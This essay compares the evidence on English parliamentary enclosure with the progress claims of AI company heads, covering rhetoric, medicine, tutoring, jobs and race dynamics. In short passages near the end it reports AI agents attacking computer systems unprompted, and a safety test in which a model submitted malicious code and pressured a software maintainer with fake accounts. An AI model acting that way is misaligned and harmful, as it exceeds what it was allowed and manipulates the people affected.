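Their actual estimate is 45 per cent. It applies to parishes where an easier committee could have changed the decision, and these probably had more to gain than most. For the average parish, they put the effect 75 to 78 per cent lower, at about 10 per cent. The main estimate is also imprecise, and it falls to zero when they leave out more than about 100 of the nearest parishes. This may only be because parishes further away had different MPs, but the estimate could also reflect something else about the area that affected both petitions and yields.

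In *The Efficiency and Distributional Consequences of Eighteenth Century Enclosures* (1982), Robert Allen, who coined the term "Engels' pause", had found no gain. He used figures that Young himself had collected from 231 farms in the late 1760s. For each farm, Allen worked out the surplus (the revenue left after paying for everything except the land) and who received it.

| | Surplus per acre | Rent | Tithes and taxes | Left for the farmer |
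|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open farms | £2.16 | £0.73 | £0.21 | £1.22 |
| Enclosed farms | £1.00 | £0.65 | £0.12 | £0.24 |

The open farms look more than twice as productive, mainly because these acreages leave out the commons where open-field farmers grazed their sheep. Once Allen allowed for commons, soil and climate, open and enclosed farms were about equally efficient. But open-field farmers kept more than half of the surplus. Nearly every enclosure act cancelled the existing leases, so landlords could raise the rent and take that share.

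If Allen is right, higher rents don't prove that the land was producing more. This weakens another of Heldring and colleagues' findings, that rents on land owned by charities rose by about 25 per cent after enclosure. They object that nobody knows how Young chose his farms, since he arranged much of his tour with people he met at the York races. Allen also says that his results apply only to light soils. Enclosure may have helped more on heavy clay, where it could bring better drainage or a switch to pasture.

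Allen's figures show that the improvers exaggerated how backward the open fields were. Farmers there were already growing turnips and clover, the crops that did most to restore the soil. But they grew them on 13 per cent of their ploughed land, compared with 23 per cent on enclosed farms, so the improvers were right that new methods spread more slowly in the open fields.

Other estimates lie between the extremes. Allen later found that wheat yields were about 2 per cent higher in enclosed parishes, while the historian Michael Turner put the gain at about 25 per cent. Enclosure probably raised yields modestly in most places and by a lot in a few.

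### Who got the gain

The large landowners gained most. Heldring and colleagues measured how unequally each parish's land was divided, on a scale from 0, where everyone owns the same amount, to 1, where one person owns everything. The average was 0.74, and they estimate that an enclosure act raised it by 0.22. Tenant farmers lost income if Allen is right about rents.

Humphries, in *Enclosures, Common Rights, and Women* (1990), argued that common rights were still valuable to working people at this time, although many historians thought they were worth little. She estimated their value from the prices of the rights themselves or of goods like those the commons provided. The commons were used mostly by women and children, so losing common rights changed a wife's position in her family as well as the family's income. The whole household came to depend more on wages, and therefore on an employer.

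Historians still dispute how many labourers had such rights. J. M. Neeson argued in *Commoners* (1993) that many families in Northamptonshire lived partly off the commons until Parliament enclosed the land. But Leigh Shaw-Taylor (2001) concluded that few labourers in the south and east Midlands could keep a cow even before enclosure. If so, enclosure did less harm than Neeson thought, because most labourers already depended on wages.

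It's harder to tell what people in the towns gained. The price of wheat more than doubled between 1790 and 1812, when enclosure was at its height, but war, bad harvests and inflation explain much of the rise. Wheat might have cost even more without enclosure. About a third of parishes were enclosed by act of Parliament. If their yields rose by between 10 and 45 per cent, and they grew wheat on as much land as before, the national crop was between 3 and 15 per cent larger than it would have been without enclosure. That would have affected prices noticeably, because people have to eat and even a small shortage makes bread much more expensive. England's population nearly tripled between 1750 and 1850, and British farms still grew most of the wheat it ate.

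According to the publisher's summary of Allen's *Enclosure and the Yeoman* (1992), enclosures and large farms enriched landowners "without benefiting consumers, workers, or farmers". That conclusion would follow from Allen's low estimate of the gain in yields, but it is too harsh if the higher estimates are right.

Landowners didn't always want food to be cheap, though. In 1815 Parliament voted to keep foreign wheat off the market until the price at home reached 80 shillings a quarter, well above its level before the war. Bread became much cheaper only later in the century, mainly because of American grain.

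### Landowners judging landowners

Nearly everyone who judged an enclosure bill owned land himself. In 1825 a committee of the House of Commons found that such bills had generally gone to the members "most interested in the result". Hammond and Hammond found an example in the letters of George Selwyn, an MP who chaired the committee on a 1775 bill to enclose King's Sedgmoor in Somerset. Selwyn hoped the bill would free Lord Bolingbroke "from all his difficulties", meaning his debts. In the letters the Hammonds quote, Selwyn never mentions growing more food. But the House rejected the bill by 59 votes to 35, because its promoters had shown the villagers a different version.

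W. E. Tate, who studied MPs' conduct over enclosure for years, thought that some had gone out of their way to help with bills for parishes where they or their friends had land, but he denied that they did so systematically. About a fifth of enclosure bills failed, which also suggests that the committees did some real checking. Tate is probably right, but an honest committee could still harm the poor, because the rules it applied measured support for a bill by acreage rather than by the number of people.

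The improvers' beliefs about crops were easier to trust than their beliefs about the poor. Landowners had an interest in believing that enclosed land grew more wheat, but anyone near Childersley could check by looking at the crops there. The belief that keeping a cow made a labourer idle came mostly from employers, landlords and land agents. They could have checked it by finding out how families with cows were managing, but few tried.

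### What the commoners thought

In 1797, people with common rights at Raunds in Northamptonshire petitioned against an enclosure bill, which Parliament nevertheless passed. They said its promoters were acting "under Pretence of improving Lands". The petitioners said their cows kept their families alive in winter, when nobody would sell them milk. They also argued that the open fields served the public by supplying graziers with cheap young animals and the navy with strong men.

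Some commoners used force. At Otmoor in August 1800, crowds stopped the promoters from putting notices on the church doors, and in 1814 armed crowds stopped them again. In Lincolnshire, people destroyed the posts and rails around Haute Huntre Fen, and the commissioners had to ask Parliament for permission to dig ditches instead.

Most places had no riot, but this doesn't show that people agreed to enclosure. Opposing a bill was expensive, and the promoters could warn a small owner that he would get worse land if he resisted. In 1768 several owners at Winfrith Newburgh in Dorset told Parliament that they had signed the petition for enclosure because of "Threats and Menaces". The Board's own reporter on Bedfordshire wrote in 1808 that the poor had "invariably been inimical to enclosures".

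The story of improvement seems to have convinced few of the people who had to give something up. An act of Parliament bound them whether they believed the story or not, so it had to persuade only landowners and MPs, much as Abercrombie, Hill and Turner would expect.

### Arthur Young changes his mind

Young made another tour in 1800, when the cost of poor relief was rising fast. He noticed that cottagers who had managed to keep a little land tried hard to avoid asking for relief. He had once thought the benefit of commons to the poor was "perfectly contemptible", but he now re-examined the enclosure acts to see how they had affected such cottagers.

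Young published the results in 1801 in *An inquiry into the propriety of applying wastes*, which argued for using uncultivated land to support the poor. He wrote that 19 out of 20 enclosure bills had injured the poor, and that a poor man could truthfully say he had owned a cow and "an Act of Parliament has taken it from me". One commissioner told him that he regretted helping to injure 2,000 people in 20 parishes.

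Young's detailed evidence was less extreme. According to William Cunningham's *The Industrial Revolution*, he had full information on 37 enclosed parishes, and the labourers were unharmed in 12 of them. Enclosure therefore hurt labourers in about two thirds of these parishes, not 95 per cent.

Young had become deeply religious after his youngest daughter died in 1797, and this may have made him more willing to notice suffering. But he went on supporting enclosure, and his comparison of Childersley and Hardwicke came seven years after the *Inquiry*. He had changed his mind about who gained from enclosure because he had new evidence on that, but he had no such reason to change his views on wheat.

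Young found it harder to persuade the powerful men around him. Lord Carrington, by then president of the Board, let him print the *Inquiry* only if it didn't appear as an official document. When Young reread it in 1806, he wrote that it "never had the smallest effect except in exciting opposition and ridicule".

### The verdict, and what a cow would have cost

Landowners were right that enclosure made farms more productive, though probably by less than they said, and people in the towns may well have benefited. But their account was wrong about the commoners who lost their grazing and the farmers whose rents rose.

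The landowners were also right that somebody needed the authority to overrule a holdout. When enclosing a parish required unanimous agreement, one owner could block a change that would have helped nearly everybody. But that authority didn't have to belong to the largest landowners. A 1781 pamphlet proposed that the commoners elect the commissioners by ballot, and in 1845 Parliament appointed central commissioners to prevent local injustice.

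There were alternatives to enclosure. An act of 1773 let three quarters of a village's farmers, with the consent of the landowner and tithe-owner, change how they farmed the open fields. They could then introduce turnips and clover without abolishing anybody's rights. This probably couldn't have achieved everything enclosure did, since the strips would still have been scattered.

The best alternative was probably to enclose and compensate the losers. Suppose enclosing one parish would raise its output by £200 a year after all costs, but its cottagers would lose grazing worth £80. The landowners could pay them £80 and still be £120 better off. In a second parish, enclosure wouldn't raise output at all, but it would let landlords take £200 a year from farmers and cottagers. If landowners have to compensate everyone who loses, they will enclose the first parish but not the second. A theoretical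 paper, *A Model of Enclosures* (2023), similarly concludes that requiring more compensation reduces inefficient enclosures that would lower wages.

In practice, the compensation was often too small to be useful. At Stanwell in Middlesex, the commissioners gave a cottager named John Carter less than an acre, which couldn't feed a cow. Keeping a cow in milk also takes a bull, and few cottagers could own both. *'The Bull is Half the Herd'*, a study of cottagers and enclosure, finds that even commoners who received land ended up worse off. People who had used the common without a legal right usually got nothing.

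The Board of Agriculture had seen this problem. Its draft of a general enclosure bill in 1796 reserved land for labourers, rent-free for 50 years if they built a cottage on it, and gave fuel land to everyone who had been cutting fuel, whether or not they had a legal right. It also made the richer owners pay for fences that the poorest couldn't afford. The bill failed even after committees of MPs removed the land for labourers, limited the fuel land to people with an established right, and let small owners mortgage their land to pay for the fences.

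A few villages provided better for the poor. At Broad Somerford in Wiltshire, the rector insisted in 1806 on half an acre for each cottage on the waste and eight more acres for the villagers to share, and several neighbouring parishes copied him. But the historian Gilbert Slater estimated that no more than 1 per cent of the enclosure acts before 1845 made any provision for the poor.

Providing properly for cottagers would have taken little land. In the 1770s another supporter of enclosure, John Arbuthnot, had suggested giving each cottage three or four acres of grass that its owner could never sell. In a parish of 2,000 acres with 50 cottages, three acres each would take 150 acres, or 7.5 per cent of the land, which is less than tithe-owners commonly received. The parish would have kept nearly all of the extra wheat, but landowners who agreed with Mr Bishton would still have objected, because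 a labourer with three acres and a cow didn't have to work for them every day.

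## An open case: what the heads of AI companies say about progress

Historians can compare what English landowners promised with what their fields later produced, but nobody can yet do the same for the best-known progress stories about artificial intelligence (AI), because most of the promised progress is still in the future. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published *The Intelligence Age* in September 2024. Dario Amodei, who runs its rival Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace* the next month. Both men have written more since, and readers can already check some of their claims.

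### Two essays from 2024

In an essay of about a thousand words, Altman expects children to have virtual tutors, adults to have teams of AI experts working for them, and people eventually to repair the climate and settle in space. He wants far more chips and energy because AI keeps improving as developers give it more computing power and data. Otherwise, he warns, countries could fight wars over AI and it could become a tool for the rich. *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"*, from heise online, highlights this warning. Altman expects AI to have both good and bad effects on jobs, but observes that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter.

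Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* is longer and more guarded. He asks what could happen in the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI," a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs in millions of copies. He thought it might arrive as early as 2026. He then lists what would slow progress. Cells grow at their own speed, some data don't exist yet, some systems are too chaotic to predict, people and laws obstruct change, and nothing can break the laws of physics.

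Even with these limits, Amodei guesses that biology could make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He thinks that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as gene editing, drives more than half of the progress in biology. The same few researchers often make these discoveries, often years after they became possible. He infers that biology needs more talent, which AI could supply. The argument is reasonable, though it is easy to say in hindsight that a discovery was possible earlier. Amodei is less confident about poverty and sees no strong reason to think that AI naturally favours democracy.

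### What they have written since

Altman's later posts argue more openly for investment. In *Three Observations* (February 2025), he writes that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into it, so each equal step up in intelligence might cost ten times as much as the one before. Investors would soon stop paying unless each step was also worth at least ten times as much, so he adds that the value of these steps grows faster than exponentially. He cites measurements for the first claim but only asserts the second, and he doesn't say who receives the value.

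In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman admitted that "whole classes of jobs" would go away. He planned to make sure that AI systems do what people really want, and then make superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) cheap and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". In a post that September, he proposed a factory that would produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. With ten gigawatts, he wrote, AI might either cure cancer or tutor every student on earth, and "no one wants to make that choice, so let's go build". He also called computing power "the literal key to increasing revenue".

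Amodei has turned from AI's benefits to its dangers. In January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) called the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) said that companies must slow down. AI had started to speed up the building of better AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. Amodei wanted outside evaluators inside every leading company, limits on the speed of AI development across democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that the heads of some other large AI companies joined the call. In November, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei proposed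 principles for a law and disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training a new model to improve its security.

### Four moves in common

Barkett compared the two 2024 essays using critical discourse analysis, a close reading of how a text's wording and omissions present power. He read each essay separately, then looked for what they shared despite their different styles, and found four rhetorical operations.

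| Operation | What the writer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-exemption | Criticises prophets, then prophesies | Amodei is put off by leaders who sound like "a prophet leading their people to salvation" |
| Teleological naturalisation | Presents AI as the next stage of history, leaving out who decided to build it | Altman: "deep learning worked" |
| Qualified acknowledgment | Admits a risk without letting it change the conclusion | Altman: "It will not be an entirely positive story" |
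| Implicit indispensability | Makes the company necessary while hardly mentioning it | In Barkett's words, firms "need only describe a future that cannot be reached without them" |

OpenAI and Anthropic compete, and their leaders write very differently, so Barkett concludes that the resemblance between their essays comes partly from the companies' position. He accepts that imitation and shared commercial pressures may explain some of it, and says he has no evidence about how readers responded. Two essays are a very small sample, and because he chose ones about the benefits of AI, they were bound to have something in common.

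It is hard to see how the head of a company could write hopefully without using at least one of the four operations. Suppose the head of a vaccine company writes that malaria could be gone in 20 years. If she mentions side effects and is still hopeful, that is qualified acknowledgment, and leaving them out makes her a propagandist. If she doesn't mention her company, she is making it implicitly indispensable, and if she does, she is advertising. Any of these criticisms could apply even if her forecast is right.

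Under Barkett's test, an admission of uncertainty counts if it narrows the claims that follow or brings in real alternatives, and he thinks Amodei's opening caveats do neither. But Amodei's list of things that would slow AI down does narrow his claims, since it is his reason for rejecting the idea that AI could transform the world within days. Barkett replies, correctly, that Amodei's numbers are still guesses. He also treats Amodei's phrase "eternal 1991", meaning a lasting victory for democracy, as a projection, although Amodei presents it as the best result of a strategy that would be very difficult to carry out.

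Barkett is more persuasive about inevitability. Amodei writes that AI's development, along with many of its benefits, "seems inevitable" because market forces drive it, while the risks "are not predetermined". Anthropic is one of those market forces, and it exists because people chose to found it and investors chose to fund it.

Amodei's essay of September 2026 does better by Barkett's test, because the risks change what he recommends. Someone could check whether running a company explains the four operations by looking for them in essays by optimists who don't run one. If a retired biologist with no shares in AI uses the same operations, they are probably features of optimism in general.

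### Dismissing it as hype

The first claim in a progress story is that an improvement occurs, and many critics of AI companies have attacked it by saying the technology doesn't really work. In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) wrote that all existing AI systems are "undoubtedly" built for specific domains, and that language models are not general-purpose in any meaningful way. He compared them to parrots that reproduce words by statistical rules.

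This was already doubtful in 2025 and is more doubtful now. In June 2025 Altman predicted that 2026 would probably bring systems that "can figure out novel insights". In November 2026 a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. Company heads have an interest in claiming rapid progress, but outsiders have found it too. When the ARC Prize Foundation released a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of it and the best models scored under 1 per cent. By November one model had scored 79 per cent on the standard version.

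Rehak also defines general AI as having consciousness and emotions, but neither Altman's story nor Amodei's depends on AI having them. His point that companies choose what their systems are for, and should be accountable for the results, would hold no matter how capable the systems became.

Some critics misdescribe the story. A column in Ars Technica, *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026), took the thesis of *The Gentle Singularity* to be that "AI is all upside". But in that essay Altman writes about lost jobs and the harm a small flaw could do when hundreds of millions of people use the same system.

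Capable AI does not by itself make life better. In 2024 Amodei counted his five to ten years from the arrival of powerful AI, so nobody could say when they would end. In September 2026 he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases "in the next 5–10 years", which people can check between 2031 and 2036. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who worries about the dangers of AI, complains that Amodei asserts AI's great potential more than he argues for it.

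### Who has gained so far

Altman wrote in 2024 that "everyone's life can be better than anyone's life is now". This is a stricter standard than a larger total, or even a gain for everybody, because the poorest person would have to end up better off than the richest person is today. The claim is about what is possible, so evidence from 2026 can't refute it, but that evidence can show whether the benefits have started to spread.

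Medicine provides some of the best evidence for the optimists. Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported on a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI found 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for pairs of radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Slightly fewer women in the AI group had cancers diagnosed between screenings, but that difference could be due to chance. The trial supports Altman's and Amodei's optimism about AI in medicine, but it doesn't show that medicine needs OpenAI or Anthropic, because the software came from ScreenPoint Medical, a specialist Dutch firm.

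Altman has repeatedly promised AI tutoring, which has had mixed results. Google DeepMind reported that eight weeks of lessons with its AI tutor in Sierra Leone raised mathematics scores by more than a typical year of schooling does, and that the strongest students gained most. Oreopoulos and Low found that adding an AI tutor to an online course in 18 Tennessee schools made little difference, and that students seldom used it. Liu and colleagues found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades at an American university.

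Programmers have used AI more than almost anyone, but the gains shrink between writing code and getting people to use the software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but the number of software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads didn't rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, check it and persuade somebody to use it. Amodei's own argument about limiting factors would predict this result, which counts against the productivity bandwagon's assumption that higher output automatically benefits the public.

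The evidence on jobs is harder to interpret. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but the total number of people employed had not clearly fallen. Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially, and hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs barely exposed to AI. A general slump in hiring might therefore explain part of the American figure, just as booms explained the apparent success of the tax cuts in the hundred-year example.

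Some people are paying for AI without using it. Data centres have bought so many memory chips that the research firm IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by about 29 per cent in 2026. Most people who buy phones costing less than $200 are not rich, and IDC forecasts that sales of these phones will fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027.

Altman reassures his readers by calling job change after the Industrial Revolution "a good recent example" of how people adapt. People did adapt, but only after the decades of flat wages that Robert Allen called Engels' pause. A young graduate who can't find a first job in 2026 could accept everything Altman says about 2100 and still ask who will support her until then.

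### Why these companies

The companies built these models, but with a lot of help. Barkett cites the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who argues that public money paid for much of the research behind the internet and deep learning, the technique that modern AI uses. The public would also probably have had similar technology before long if any one of these companies had never existed. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI found that the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic were roughly tied on its overall index, and that the best freely available Chinese models were some months behind.

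In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) uses this fact to defend his position. He argues that others will build powerful AI whatever Anthropic does, that authoritarian states must not build it first, and that a careful company can make the whole industry safer by example. He calls this last idea a "Race to the Top" and admits that it works better for a company in the lead, although leading also speeds everyone up. So he claims only that AI is safer because Anthropic builds it, not that the public needs Anthropic to have AI.

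Suppose, as a made-up example, that three companies are building powerful AI, and each has a separate 4 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 11.5 per cent. If a more careful company joins them, with a risk of only 1 per cent, the total rises to 12.4 per cent. If it persuades the other three by example to cut their risks to 3 per cent each, the total falls to 9.6 per cent. But if the extra competition makes them hurry, and their risks rise to 5 per cent each, the total becomes 15.1 per cent. The careful company's own risk matters much less than its effect on the others, unless its AI can also protect people from the others' AI, as Amodei hopes.

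As evidence of that effect, Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic over other companies because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell those companies, which then take more interest in the practice. This is plausible, but it rests on the word of an owner of the company. The dates of published safety policies fit his account. Anthropic published a policy on testing for dangerous abilities in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. However, the British government had asked leading companies for safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so some might have written one anyway.

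Critics also compare what the company says with what it does. d'Ancona (2026), in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, contrasts its talk of averting catastrophe with its trillion-dollar share sale. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a claim that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. Amodei could answer that a company that slowed down alone would lose its influence, which is why he wants rules that bind everyone. Carnegie said much the same about his twelve-hour shifts. This argument may be true in both cases, but it means we can't tell from the company's behaviour whether it would rather be careful or be first.

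OpenAI says it should lead because it will share the technology widely. In its policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) promises to resist the consolidation of power "in the hands of the few". The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* points out that Altman contrasts power held by a few companies with power held by the people, without mentioning the option of many competing providers. A billion people can have access to a system while one company decides what it does, much as every cottager in a parish could buy bread made from a landlord's wheat.

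### What else was possible

James O'Sullivan argues in "The Politics of Superintelligence" (*Noema*, December 2025) that predictions of superintelligence, whether hopeful or frightening, make a few companies look like the natural managers of the future and distract people from present harms and from other ways to develop AI. The technology journalist Brian Merchant argues in *Blood in the Machine* (2023), his history of the Luddites, that these English textile workers, who broke machines in the 1810s, objected less to machinery than to owners using it against them. He thinks workers today face a similar dispute with technology companies.

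Neither argument shows that another arrangement would do as well. One public alternative is Apertus, a language model that two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. Anyone can inspect its data and methods. It was much weaker than the leading commercial models, and its makers had much less money. The Rochdale cooperators had a similar problem when their mill needed more capital. A government could put far more money into such a project, as European governments did for the particle physics laboratory CERN, but no one has yet shown that this would produce AI comparable to the leading commercial models.

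Another alternative is to build AI more slowly. Amodei still says that stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable". Yet if companies and governments can agree on a speed limit, as he now proposes, the earlier speed was partly a choice. He says a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. That is a reason for having waited, but it doesn't show that slowing down was impossible.

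Amodei's proposal would also suit the companies already in the lead. He writes that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A rule that holds every company to the same pace keeps the leaders ahead. It could still be a good rule, but whether it serves the public would depend on details such as who sets the limit and whether newcomers have to meet the same costs as the leaders.

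### Warnings from the people selling it

A warning can support a claim to authority, just as a promise can. If AI might destroy civilisation, it must be very powerful, and it seems to need experts to control it. Merchant made this argument in a *Los Angeles Times* column in March 2023, suggesting that AI companies were frightening people partly to advertise. Quartz read one of Amodei's essays on the dangers of AI as "a positioning statement" that presents Anthropic as the only company openly worrying about them.

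Both may be right about the effect, but that doesn't make the warnings false. The owner of a chemical works may warn that chlorine is deadly to keep amateurs out of the business, and the warning would still be true. As with the mill towns, a visitor who doubts the owner can ask an inspector. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on a test in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had switched off some of the usual safeguards, and it found that no harm resulted. Here the evidence of misbehaviour comes from a body that isn't selling the product, though it doesn't prove Amodei's fear that a later system could take over the internet.

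Warnings also hurt the people who give them, since they invite regulation and frighten customers. Companies sometimes try to limit this harm. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* describes OpenAI's part in an Illinois bill as "a company writing rules to limit its own accountability". A company that warns of disaster while asking for less liability deserves more suspicion than one that asks for inspectors, though the inspectors' independence also needs checking.

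### Whether the public agrees

Over a billion people use ChatGPT every week. In a Gallup survey from the third quarter of 2026, 53 per cent of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year. People use these tools because they find them helpful or because their employers expect it, so their use doesn't show that they accept the companies' authority over what comes next.

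Many people surveyed are unconvinced. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 56 per cent of AI experts thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, but only 17 per cent of the public did. Abercrombie, Hill and Turner would expect roughly this pattern, with the story most popular among the people closest to power. But opinion differs between countries. In another Pew survey that year, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with about one in six South Koreans.

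People who protest against AI don't all reject the same part of the story. In September 2025 a man went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco to demand that it stop. He believed the warnings about AI but denied that they gave Anthropic a reason to build it. Residents who campaign against data centres usually talk about electricity bills, water and noise, and may have no opinion about superintelligence. PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* reported that someone threw an incendiary device at Altman's house in April 2026, though one attack is very little evidence of what the public thinks.

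Many Americans seem to want the benefits of AI but don't trust the companies to decide how fast to develop it. In a Gallup survey from the spring of 2025, 80 per cent said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development. Amodei published his call for slower development more than a year later.
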